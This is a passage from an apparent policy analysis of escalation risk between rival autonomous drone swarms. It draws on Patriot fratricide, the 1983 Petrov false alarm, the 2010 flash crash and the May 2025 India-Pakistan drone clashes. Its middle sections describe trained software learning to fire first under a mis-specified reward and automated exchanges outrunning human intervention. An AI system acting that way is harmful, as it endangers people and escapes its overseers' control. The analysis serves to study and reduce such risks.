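The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But about 60 Patriot units operated among 41,000 coalition flights, which gave them millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. They shot down two of these aircraft, about one flight in 20,000. By Hawley's count they engaged only 11 targets in total, so almost one engagement in five hit a friendly aircraft, whereas in the strait every alarm is false until one side attacks.

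The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for rare mistakes. A general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew to be effectively fully automatic. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) uses the Patriot to warn that faster combat will push operators to trust software. Leys also notes that one side's machine error could lead the other side's commanders to miscalculate.

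Removing the software's freedom to fire also has a drawback. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission for every launch. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for units to do that. People also make friendly-fire mistakes with less automation. When the United States lost F-15s to friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026, a Kuwaiti fighter with a pilot aboard was suspected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

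### Whether good organisations can prevent these accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems have parts that interact in ways nobody foresees, and they are tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Backups can make matters worse by adding more interactions. According to Downer, Perrow thought the space shuttle's many backups made it unpredictable even to its designers.

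The standby launchers fit this theory well, since a new safeguard interacted with automatic mode in a way the officer did not expect. A swarm may have both of Perrow's features by design, because its group behaviour emerges from many local interactions and its drones respond to one another within moments.

Other scholars, including Gene Rochlin and Todd La Porte, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the low accident rate partly to redundancy. On US Navy ships, for example, members of a navigation team know one another's work and have time to check it. They also compare satellite positions with bearings on landmarks, and the two methods are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

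Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) against the record of American nuclear forces, which had every reason to avoid accidents. Downer reports Sagan's finding that false indications from safety devices and backup systems had nearly triggered nuclear war. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces his conclusion that the military had done worse than people knew but better than they should have expected. He attributed the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

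The more hopeful findings apply best to organisations that can practise constantly and correct small errors before they grow. A carrier's crew, for example, launches and lands real aircraft day after day. But A's operators may never have seen a real attack by B's swarm, and a software update can make some of their experience outdated. If they also have only seconds to intervene, Perrow's theory is probably the better guide.

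### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that Soviet forces were on alert for retaliation because they had shot down an airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Oko soon reported four more launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

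Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars showed nothing. He was right, although he later said he had not been certain. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

One system misread sunlight and reported five launches. Because the five warnings shared a cause, they were little better evidence of an attack than a single warning, yet they would have satisfied a rule that required three. Petrov did better by looking for evidence that sunlight could not affect.

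Petrov's example is only partly reassuring. His job was to report an attack, not to order a launch, so nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed it. His best argument that the alarm was false would also be weaker in the strait, where an attack might well begin with a handful of drones. He also had minutes to think, which an operator supervising a swarm may not have.

### Checks for shared causes of error

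An assessor can begin by listing everything that A's drones share, including their software, its training data, their cameras, their radio network and the direction of the sun. For each item, the assessor should ask whether one fault could make three drones report an attack at the same time. The list should also include maintenance. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which several engines failed because the same people had serviced all three and left the same seals off each.

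The warnings should also come from different kinds of sensor. If at least one of the three must come from radar, glare alone cannot set off the alarm. A could also have two separate teams write the software that interprets the images. Downer reports that different designs improve reliability, but by less than full independence would. Engineers with similar training tend to produce similar designs, and bad weather can interfere with very different sensors at once.

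Each report should record which drone made the original observation and when, so that the software counts a repeated report only once. An operator should be able to see when 30 alarms all come from one image.

Exercises can test whether operators challenge false warnings. Bunn proposed using mock attacks to measure how guard forces of different sizes perform. A could insert false warnings into its training, some from one drone and some from many, and count how often operators challenge each kind. If operators challenge warnings from one drone but accept those from many, A should not count the operators as a safeguard against common-mode failure.

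A can use flight records to check whether the drones' errors are independent. If they are, A should see three false warnings in the same hour about once in 880 hours. If this happens twice in the first 100 hours, the drones almost certainly share a source of error, because independent errors would produce that result less than 1 per cent of the time.

Showing that a shared fault is rare takes much longer. To be 95 per cent confident that one occurs less than once in 1,000 hours, A would need to fly the swarm for about 3,000 hours without one, which is about four months of flying day and night. A would have to start again after a major software update, and testing in summer would reveal little about faults caused by glare from a low winter sun.

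## Testing how opposing swarms react to each other

A false alarm in A's swarm becomes more dangerous when B's swarm is close enough to react. A's drones turn to meet an attack that isn't happening, B's software detects the turn and responds, and the response appears to confirm A's false alarm. This can happen even when both sides' software works as designed. Whether the exchange dies out or grows depends on how the two swarms interact, so neither government can tell which will happen by examining only its own drones.

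### The split-second scenario

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which two rivals believe war could break out and have deployed swarms close together. Each side's software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading or by counterattacking before it loses its drones. But the apparent attack may be only sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, or a malfunction. Any of these could start an exchange of fire that turns the crisis into war.

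*Stepping back from the brink* (2021) traces the basic idea to a 2004 article by Altmann, who warned that autonomous weapons on both sides "would create strong pressures for fast attack".

The argument depends on speed. Petrov had time to doubt the Soviet false alarm of 1983 because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, but officers may have only seconds when swarms face each other at close range. A side that waits for its officers to decide could lose its drones to a faster opponent, so both sides have a reason to let software decide.

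The exchange also depends on both sides' drones being allowed to fire back without human approval. If A's drones need an officer's approval for each attack, the exchange can go no faster than A's officers can approve attacks, even if B's side is fully automatic.

### The response ratio

Suppose sun glint makes 5 of side A's drones turn to attack side B's swarm, and B's software responds by turning some of its own drones against A's. In a simple model, whether the exchange grows depends on the response ratio, which is the size of one side's reaction divided by the size of the move it reacts to.

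If both sides have a ratio of 1.2, B answers 5 drones with 6, A answers 6 with 7.2, and B answers that with 8.6. (Drones come in whole numbers, but fractions keep the arithmetic simple.) After *n* reactions, the size of the latest move is

5 × 1.2ⁿ.

This reaches 192 drones after 20 reactions and 230 after 21, which is more than the 200 that each side has in the air. If each reaction takes 2 seconds, the number passes 200 in 42 seconds.

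Most of the growth comes late. An operator who needs 20 seconds to understand what is happening and order a halt will face a move of 31 drones, but one who needs 40 seconds will face a move of 192.

| Response ratio on both sides | Reactions until a move exceeds 200 drones | Time at 2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | never | – |
| 1.1 | 39 | 78 seconds |
| 1.2 | 21 | 42 seconds |
| 1.5 | 10 | 20 seconds |
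| 2.0 | 6 | 12 seconds |

With a ratio of 0.8, the moves shrink from 5 drones to 4, then 3.2, and the exchange dies out after about 25 drones in all. Above a ratio of 1, each move is larger than the last. A software update that raised both sides' ratios from 0.95 to 1.05 would therefore turn a fading exchange into a growing one, even though the change would look minor in a test of a single reaction. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call such a sudden shift in a system's overall behaviour a phase transition.

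The two sides can have different ratios. Suppose B's is 1.5 and A's is 0.6. B answers A's 5 drones with 7.5, A answers with 4.5, B with 6.75 and A with 4.05. Each full round multiplies the exchange by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it shrinks by a tenth every four seconds. One cautious side can therefore make the exchange shrink without the other's agreement.

If the other side's ratio is 1.5, though, A's must be below 1/1.5, or about 0.67, for the exchange to shrink. If A chose 0.7, the product would be 1.05 and the exchange would still grow, but it would take about four and a half minutes to pass 200 drones. Even that delay would help, because it would give both governments time to intervene.

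An exchange that dies out can still involve many drones. With ratios of 1.5 and 0.6, A would send 50 drones in total and B would send 75 before it ended. A's commanders might dislike B always sending more drones than they do, and might raise their own ratio in response.

### Delay, range, ammunition and thresholds

In the model, every reaction is instant, proportionate and repeatable. Real swarms would react differently, which could make an exchange either safer or more dangerous.

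Delay can make a modest response excessive. Suppose B's drones need 30 seconds to reach A's 5 intruders. B's software checks for intruders every 2 seconds and sends 5 more drones each time it still detects them. By the time the first group arrives, B will have sent 75 drones. Its designers could prevent this by making the software count the drones already on their way, but A can't know whether they did.

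Distance between the swarms usually leaves time to stop an attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 1.2 kilometres in 42 seconds, and needs 12 minutes to reach a swarm 20 kilometres away. Within a minute, the software could order every drone to attack, but most of the damage would come later, and a recall order could still prevent it if the radio link worked. Split-second escalation is therefore mainly a risk when the swarms are very close together.

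If each attacking drone is used up, neither side can keep sending larger attacks. With both ratios at 1.2, B would have sent 161 drones after its seventh reply. Its eighth, 30 seconds into the exchange, would require 77, but B would have only 39 left in the air. By then A would have used almost all of its 200. The exchange would stop by itself, but only after destroying most of both swarms.

Thresholds make reactions sudden. B's software might ignore any move by fewer than 10 drones and send 100 against a move by 10 or more. A could send 9 drones towards B a hundred times and conclude that B's swarm was harmless, when adding one more drone would bring out 100. Rounding up to whole drones can also sustain an exchange that should fade. If each side responds with 0.8 times as many drones as the other just sent, 5 drones are met with 4, and the response to those 4 is 3.2, which rounds back up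 to 4. The exchange then continues at 4 drones a move until somebody stops it or one side runs out.

The ratio of 1.2 is invented, and nobody has published measurements of such a ratio for real swarms. The model helps identify what to ask about real swarms, most importantly whether the product of the two ratios could exceed 1.

### The $23.7 million book

Altmann and Sauer note that runaway exchanges between computer programs already happen in civilian life. One of their examples fits the response-ratio model almost exactly. In 2011 a researcher tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91.

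The AI Incident Database's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how two sellers drove up a book's price by reacting to each other. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Together, these changes multiplied both prices by about 1.268 each day, a 27 per cent increase. Over eight rounds, bordeebook's price rose from $3.54 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

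Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if anyone ordered one. Neither seller had set a maximum price. Profnath's ratio was below 1, but it needed to be below 0.79 to stop the two prices from climbing.

The exchange was also slow enough that somebody could have stopped it on any day for weeks, but apparently nobody was looking. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Nobody had bought the book at the absurd prices, so no harm was done.

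### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the American stock market plunged and recovered within about half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied trading in a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, an investment fund began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

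This created a loop, because heavier trading made the program sell faster. During the crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first but then sold aggressively as the price fell. In 13 minutes the contract lost 5.1 per cent of its value, and buyers' outstanding orders fell to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

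At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose by 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The pause worked by giving buyers a chance to return, and nobody had to find and switch off the program that had started the trouble.

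But the pause covered only one market. Some individual shares and funds kept falling, and by 3 p.m. more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 20 minutes earlier. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a broader rule that regulators approved in June, which required every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

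### Where the comparison fails

Leys uses the same two cases to argue that rival autonomous weapons could enter a destructive loop, and says that competing algorithms set off the flash crash. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse without causing it, since it began with an unusually large sale that people had decided to make. In the strait, too, fast software may be most dangerous when a human decision has already created a crisis.

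Every trader on an exchange accepts its authority to stop trading, and a pause applies to all of them at once. Altmann and Sauer note that no such authority stands above A and B. If A alone paused its swarm for five seconds, B's drones could use the time to attack. Market prices can also recover within minutes, but the loss of a ship is permanent.

Other differences make the strait look safer. A swarm eventually runs out of drones, whereas a price can keep multiplying. Both governments would also be watching their swarms closely, while the two booksellers weren't paying attention. And computer programs trade with one another constantly without causing a crash, so a few memorable failures are weak evidence of how often swarms would fail. The civilian cases are good evidence that two sensible rules can produce an absurd result together, but they can't be used to estimate how likely this is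 between weapons.

### Why neither side can run the real test

A would like to know B's response ratio before a crisis, but B won't share its software, because A could search it for weaknesses and learn which movements would make B's drones flee, waste their ammunition or fire first.

A can test its swarm against a copy of itself, but the result may not show how the swarm will react to B's, because a real swarm's ratio depends on what it is reacting to. The simple model leaves this out. In that model, if A and B each ran the test and the exchanges died out, both ratios would be below 1. Their product would then be below 1 too, so exchanges between A and B would also die out. In practice, A's software might respond mildly to the manoeuvres of A's own drones, which it has processed thousands of times in testing. If B's drones bunch together before they fly home to recharge, and A's software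 has only encountered bunching before an attack, its response could be far stronger than in any test.

An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows that two systems can each follow their training and still fail together. They trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The trained models failed this often even though they shared a goal, which rival swarms would not.

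Highly trained software may also behave in ways its own side doesn't expect. Leys gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly from human games and defeated the world's best player in 2017. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat the earlier program 100 games to none, using strategies experts had never seen. Leys concludes that it would be hard to predict how soldiers would interpret an autonomous weapon's actions, and harder to predict how a rival's autonomous weapon would.

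A could usefully build imitations of B's swarm from intelligence reports and test its own swarm against many versions. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing AI systems against a wide variety of others, but warn that too little variety in training can make a system badly overconfident. If 50 imitations all share a wrong assumption about B, testing against all of them is no better a check on that assumption than testing against one. B can also update its software the night before a crisis, which could make the imitations out of date.

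### How training can favour firing first

A swarm might learn its response rules through reinforcement learning instead of having engineers write them. In this method, software tries many actions in a simulation and comes to repeat those that raise its score, so it may learn to attack even if nobody programs it to.

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained two programs to collect apples in a simple computer game. Each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. Firing earned no points, but it left more apples for the shooter. The programs learned to fire more often when apples were scarce.

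A swarm could learn a similar lesson from an unrealistic simulation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a swarm loses 20 drones if it fires first, 60 if it waits and the rival attacks, and none if it waits and the rival doesn't attack. By the *a*/*b* rule, firing first loses fewer drones on average when the chance of attack is above 20/60, or one-third. Engineers want their software to practise fighting, so they make the rival attack in half of the simulated encounters. Waiting then loses an average of 30 drones, compared with 20 for firing first, so the software learns to fire first.

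In the real crisis the chance of attack might be 1 per cent, in which case waiting would lose 0.6 drones on average. The software would still fire if the encounter resembled its training. Its score also counted only drones and left out the harm of starting a war. The engineers could correct this by adding a penalty for attacking a rival that was not going to attack. If the software could not tell a peaceful rival from one about to attack, the penalty would have to be worth more than 20 drones to make it wait, because it would apply in only half of the encounters. Software that could tell them apart would need no penalty, since firing on a peaceful rival would lose 20 drones and waiting would lose none.

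Hammond and colleagues suggest that training in which one system's loss is another's gain may select for aggression, as evolution may have done in humans. Training one swarm to defeat another fits this description. But the researchers say it is still largely unknown whether systems rewarded for beating others are more prone to conflict than systems rewarded for their own results.

Recent experiments have had mixed results. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, a March 2026 study, examined AI agents that each decided whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many others wanted it. When the resource was scarce, individual learning and a greater variety of AI models both made dangerous overload more likely. Like rival swarms, the agents had to act without a common coordinator, though they weren't shooting at one another.

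In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), learning agents could use a "FIRE" action. Agents that belonged to close-knit alliances and had a built-in preference for their allies learned to reduce their aggression fastest. Some of them later fired in a sudden burst before reducing their fire again, which a test that ended earlier would have missed.

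Language models have shown restraint in some settings. *SCARCE* (2026) made AI agents share computing equipment while they worked on a series of programming tasks with deadlines. Across more than 1,500 runs, the agents developed informal rules based on reputation and returned favours, and sometimes gave up an immediate advantage to keep an earlier agreement. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents could share resources or attack one another, and with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks were more common when sharing was rarer.

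The agents in *SCARCE* could negotiate and expected to meet again. A's and B's swarms might meet only once, with no way to make promises or punish broken ones later. Cooperation would be more reassuring between agents that couldn't communicate and could destroy each other in the first round.

The choice of model also matters. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while those based on Google's Gemini often cooperated less than 60 per cent, although the models had similar capabilities. These were older models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the result suggests that A cannot infer how aggressive B's software is from how capable it is.

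### The "flash war" debate

Some writers call a war that starts through such a loop a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash. As of 2020, Leys knew of no such clash between autonomous weapons, so the debate relies on analogies and models.

Sceptics can reply, with some force, that armed forces value control and would not hand such a decision to software. Altmann and Sauer themselves acknowledge that commanders have a reason to keep people involved if weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene. Drones are also expendable, so a government can let five be destroyed while it finds out what is going on, whereas a soldier under attack may have to shoot to survive.

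Commanders are least likely to insist on human control when waiting looks most dangerous. In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only in "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. Combat between swarms could easily be fast enough to qualify. Work added that a competitor more willing to trust machines might force the United States to reconsider. A's commanders may want a person to approve every attack and still switch to automatic replies once they believe B has.

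A more persuasive objection is that a fast clash might stay local. The drones over the strait could destroy one another in under a minute without killing anyone, and both governments would then have time to think. American officers in Lin-Greenberg's wargames recommended no strikes when they lost only a drone, and a sensible government might treat the loss of 200 drones as an expensive accident.

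Whether it does so depends partly on what else the drones hit. If they strike patrol boats or people on the coast, the governments will have to account for the deaths. It also depends on how the swarms are linked to other weapons. Just as the five-second trading halt did not stop other markets from falling, halting both swarms would not stop a missile battery that had already received an automatic order to return fire.

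RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by Burgess Laird on the United States and Russia, describes further ways a clash could spread. A side may escalate early because it fears losing at machine speed. Fighting may also move too fast for leaders to exchange messages or consider diplomacy. Johnson's fear that a conventional campaign could look like an attack on nuclear forces also applies to Laird's example of NATO using swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic.

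Laird's point about signals also weakens the case for damping. A commander may reduce attacks to show restraint, but software designed to exploit every opportunity could use the lull to advance. In the ratio model, A's ratio of 0.6 calms the exchange because B's software answers a smaller move with a smaller reply. If it answers with a larger attack instead, A's restraint will not stop the exchange.

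*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes the most extreme outcome. Leaders program their red lines into fleets of drones to look tough during negotiations, and one automatic counterattack crosses the red line that triggers the next. Reversing course is difficult in practice and makes leaders look weak at home, so the fighting spreads into a global war that kills almost everyone. The paper presents this as a possible scenario and doesn't estimate its likelihood. The political pressure is the most plausible part, since leaders who had boasted about an automatic response would find it hard to call the result a mistake.

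An uneven clash could also create a new reason to strike first. Suppose the exchange leaves A with 50 drones in the air and B with none. B still has 100 on the ground, 10 in each of its 10 containers. If A attacks with its 50 drones and B stops 30, two will reach each container. If each drone has the same 0.2 chance of destroying a container as before, B will lose an average of 36 of those 100 drones. B's commanders would therefore have a strong reason to launch all 100 at once, and A's software would detect the launch within seconds.

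## Estimating how an adversary will read a swarm

When B launches its last 100 drones to save them from destruction, A sees 100 armed drones taking off, as they would at the start of an attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, even if neither wants to attack. The danger from a swarm therefore depends partly on what the other side believes about it, which an assessor can estimate, at least roughly.

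### Why swarms sharpen the security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. A bunker on B's coast doesn't alarm A, because it can't cross the strait. Jervis called a world "doubly dangerous" if attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of weapon apart. Sacks argues that the United States and China are heading towards such a world, because both keep their work on autonomous weapons so secret that neither can tell what the other's weapons are for.

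Less secrecy would help only partly, because the same drone can do several jobs. A's 200 airborne drones might be watching for an invasion, protecting A's ships or preparing to attack B's. Basrur (2025) notes in *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities* that loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target, can both watch and strike. Some cargo drones can also carry explosives, as Sohail and Aatif (2025) point out in *The Regulation of Emerging Risks in Swarm Drone Technologies*, a brief from a Pakistani think tank. A distant observer may not know whether a drone is armed, and Woodhams and Borrie warn that states in doubt may assume the worst.

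It is also hard to judge how many drones are armed. Russia mixes armed drones with Gerberas, decoys made of plywood and foam that look like a serious threat on radar. If half of A's 200 drones were decoys, B might still have to prepare for 200 armed ones. B also can't see how much autonomy A has given the software. Sacks suggests that a state could show determination by openly switching its weapons to autonomous operation, but B would have only A's word that it had switched them, or switched them back.

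Sacks also recommends demonstrating new autonomous weapons in large exercises, partly because a rival that sees one new ability will suspect that others remain hidden. That suspicion may help deter an attack, but it would also make an already frightened rival more afraid, so a demonstration is a poor way to reassure B.

The origin of a drone can be just as unclear, especially in wars with many participants. In 2018 Russian military officials suggested that the United States had supported a drone attack on Russia's Khmeimim airbase in Syria, and Russia used the attack to justify strikes on armed groups in Idlib. Woodhams and Borrie add that a state might deliberately send drones across a border and then blame a malfunction. Such excuses would make real malfunctions harder to believe.

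Officers who show restraint when they lose their own drones may not show it when they face somebody else's. In a 2018 study that Woodhams and Borrie describe, American military policymakers were unsure whether they would treat a foreign drone in US airspace any differently from a crewed aircraft. A's officers could therefore make a serious mistake if they ask only how they would feel about losing their own drones.

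### What an alarm means in peace and in a crisis

Suppose B has a warning system that detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. If the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack depends on how likely an attack was beforehand (the prior), so it need not be 99 per cent.

Suppose A attacks on 1 occasion in 1,000 in quiet times. In 100,000 occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. On the other 99,900 occasions it would give 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms would be real, so the chance that an alarm is real is about 9 per cent.

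If a crisis raised the prior to 5 per cent, 100,000 occasions would include 5,000 attacks. The system would detect 4,950 of them and raise 950 false alarms. An alarm would then mean an 84 per cent chance of attack, although the equipment and the signal on the screen would be the same.

The difference could decide whether B goes to war. If B would strike first only when it put the chance of attack above 60 per cent, it would wait in the first case and strike in the second. A single alarm would take B past that threshold at any prior above about 1.5 per cent.

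An adversary may read the same incident differently during a crisis. In 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan did not fire back. McClafferty (2026) argues in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* that if a similar accident had happened during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan could have taken it for a deliberate attack and retaliated at once.

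The 84 per cent figure also depends on the system being as reliable in a crisis as in peacetime. It probably isn't, because the sky is much busier. If A's extra flights raise the false alarm rate from 1 to 10 per cent, then with a 5 per cent prior, an alarm means only a 34 per cent chance of attack. A government still using the peacetime rate would put the chance at 84 per cent and might strike when the correct figure would justify waiting.

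By the same arithmetic, if the prior is 5 per cent and the system raises no alarm, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 1,900. B's leaders should take as much notice of the absence of an alarm as of an alarm, though they may find that difficult if they are frightened.

### How precautions raise suspicion

The prior rises partly because each side sees the other take steps that a state about to attack would also take. Suppose A puts 50 drones in the air as a precaution. B sees them and moves its warships out of port, A responds by dispersing its containers, and B calls up reservists.

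The more likely A would be to take the same precautions if it were peaceful, the less they should raise B's suspicion. Suppose B thinks an attacker would take each precaution 99 per cent of the time and a peaceful state 33 per cent of the time. Each precaution B observes then triples the odds of an attack. The table shows the results if B starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability of attack and treats each precaution as independent evidence.

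| Precautions B has seen | Chance of attack before an alarm | Chance of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 73% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 89% |

After the third precaution, one false alarm would take B past its 60 per cent threshold. A may be making the same calculation about B. In Schelling's account of warning systems, the real chance of a mistaken attack rose as the two sides reacted to each other. Here only the two governments' beliefs have changed, and neither has become more likely to attack on its own initiative.

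B's error is to ignore its own effect on A. If B realised that its warships and reservists had frightened A, it would expect even a peaceful A to take precautions perhaps 90 per cent of the time. Each precaution would then be only weak evidence of a coming attack. After four of them, B would still put the chance of attack at only 0.15 per cent, and an alarm would raise it to 13 per cent instead of 89.

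Governments often fail to make this correction. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts and former officials from India and Pakistan, draws on Jervis's idea that leaders see their own actions as peaceful and defensive. They don't notice that these actions look threatening, so they assume the other side's preparations must be aggressive. They may also assume bad faith and interpret even cautious behaviour as a trick.

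Suspicion of bad faith can make gestures of restraint useless. Suppose B's estimate of the chance of attack has reached 5 per cent, and A lands 100 drones to calm the crisis. If B thinks a peaceful state would do this 80 per cent of the time and an attacker only 20 per cent, its estimate falls to 1.3 per cent. An alarm would then raise it to 57 per cent, just below the threshold. But small drones also have to land to recharge before an attack. If B thinks an attacker would be just as likely to land them, its estimate stays at 5 per cent.

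### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir that it said belonged to terrorist groups, and Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian jets within hours. The drone exchanges that followed were the first in which both countries used drones to damage each other, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

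India says Pakistan attacked fifteen places with drones and missiles on the night of 7 May. India sent drones against Pakistani air-defence radars the next morning. Wing Commander Vyomika Singh called this a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity", in a briefing that the Consulate General of India, Istanbul published as *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 08, 2025)*.

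Pakistan's leaders called India's claim that they had attacked fifteen places in India "false, baseless, and politically motivated" (The Express Tribune, *Islamabad rejects Delhi's claim Pakistani military struck 15 locations in India*). The Indian drones therefore looked to the Pakistani public like a new attack instead of a reply. Pakistan's military spokesman called them "naked aggression" (Dawn, *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan*). The military also described them as a "desperate and panicked response" (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan downs 29 Israeli-made Harop drones used by India*, 2025).

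The evidence favours India's account of the first night, but not conclusively. The Stimson Center cites videos and eyewitness accounts of Indian air defences firing on the first two nights, but found no images of drone debris in India from the following mornings. The two sides still disagree about who started the drone exchange. In *Drone Swarms and the Risk of Escalation in South Asia*, an opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, an analyst in Islamabad writes that it began when India launched 30 drones on the same night.

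If Pakistan did launch the first drones, its commanders knew what India was replying to, and the people who misread the reply were mostly those they had not told. The misreading would still have mattered in that case, because by denying its own attack the government had made it harder to accept India's reply as the end of the matter. Some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that their government should have hit back the previous night.

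India's choice of targets added to the confusion. India thought its reply was proportionate, but it struck in Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities, while the reported Pakistani attack was on much smaller ones. India also aimed at air defences, so each radar it destroyed left Pakistan less able to stop Indian aircraft later. A Pakistani officer who accepted that India was retaliating could still have thought it was preparing for a larger attack.

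The following night's drone incursion was larger. Singh reported 300 to 400 drones at 36 locations, in the briefing that the Embassy of India, Rabat published as *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 09, 2025)*. She said they were possibly meant to test India's air defences and gather intelligence. India responded by launching armed drones at four air-defence sites and said it had destroyed one radar. Its experts were still examining the debris of the Pakistani drones to identify them.

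Airliners made the situation more dangerous because the defenders had to pick out small drones among passenger planes. India had closed part of its airspace, but Pakistan had not closed its own. Indian officers accused Pakistan of using airliners as a shield, and showed journalists the track of an Airbus that had landed at Lahore during an air-defence alert. But Pakistan may have kept its airspace open because closing it would have been awkward for a government that said it wasn't attacking anyone.

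Some observers see drones as a way to keep such fighting limited. BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* describes them as a lower-level option than jets or heavy missiles. Two of the 15 people Reuters interviewed for StratNews Global's *India Pakistan drone skirmishes signal new era in regional military rivalry* expect more drone attacks for the same reason. The first two nights partly support this view, because the drones did little damage and neither side sent crewed aircraft across the border.

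But the attacks had a cumulative effect. On the night of 9 May India struck at least eleven Pakistani military sites, mainly with missiles. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, India's director general of air operations, said that after "relentless attacks" by drones it was time to strike "where it would hurt". Woodhams and Borrie had warned in 2018 that a state might find repeated drone flights intolerable sooner than the sender expected. The drones may not have been the only cause, though, because Pakistan may have fired a ballistic missile shortly before the Indian strikes.

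A false alarm may also have played a part that night. Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that all fell on Indian territory. The Stimson Center found no evidence of this and suggests that Pakistan may have wanted an excuse to use its own missiles, or may have detected signs of an Indian attack and misinterpreted them.

One of India's targets was Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad, a little over a kilometre from the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear forces. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not meant to threaten those forces. To Pakistan, the strike could have looked like a rehearsal for destroying its nuclear command. Reports appeared that morning that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and the defence minister denied them a few hours later.

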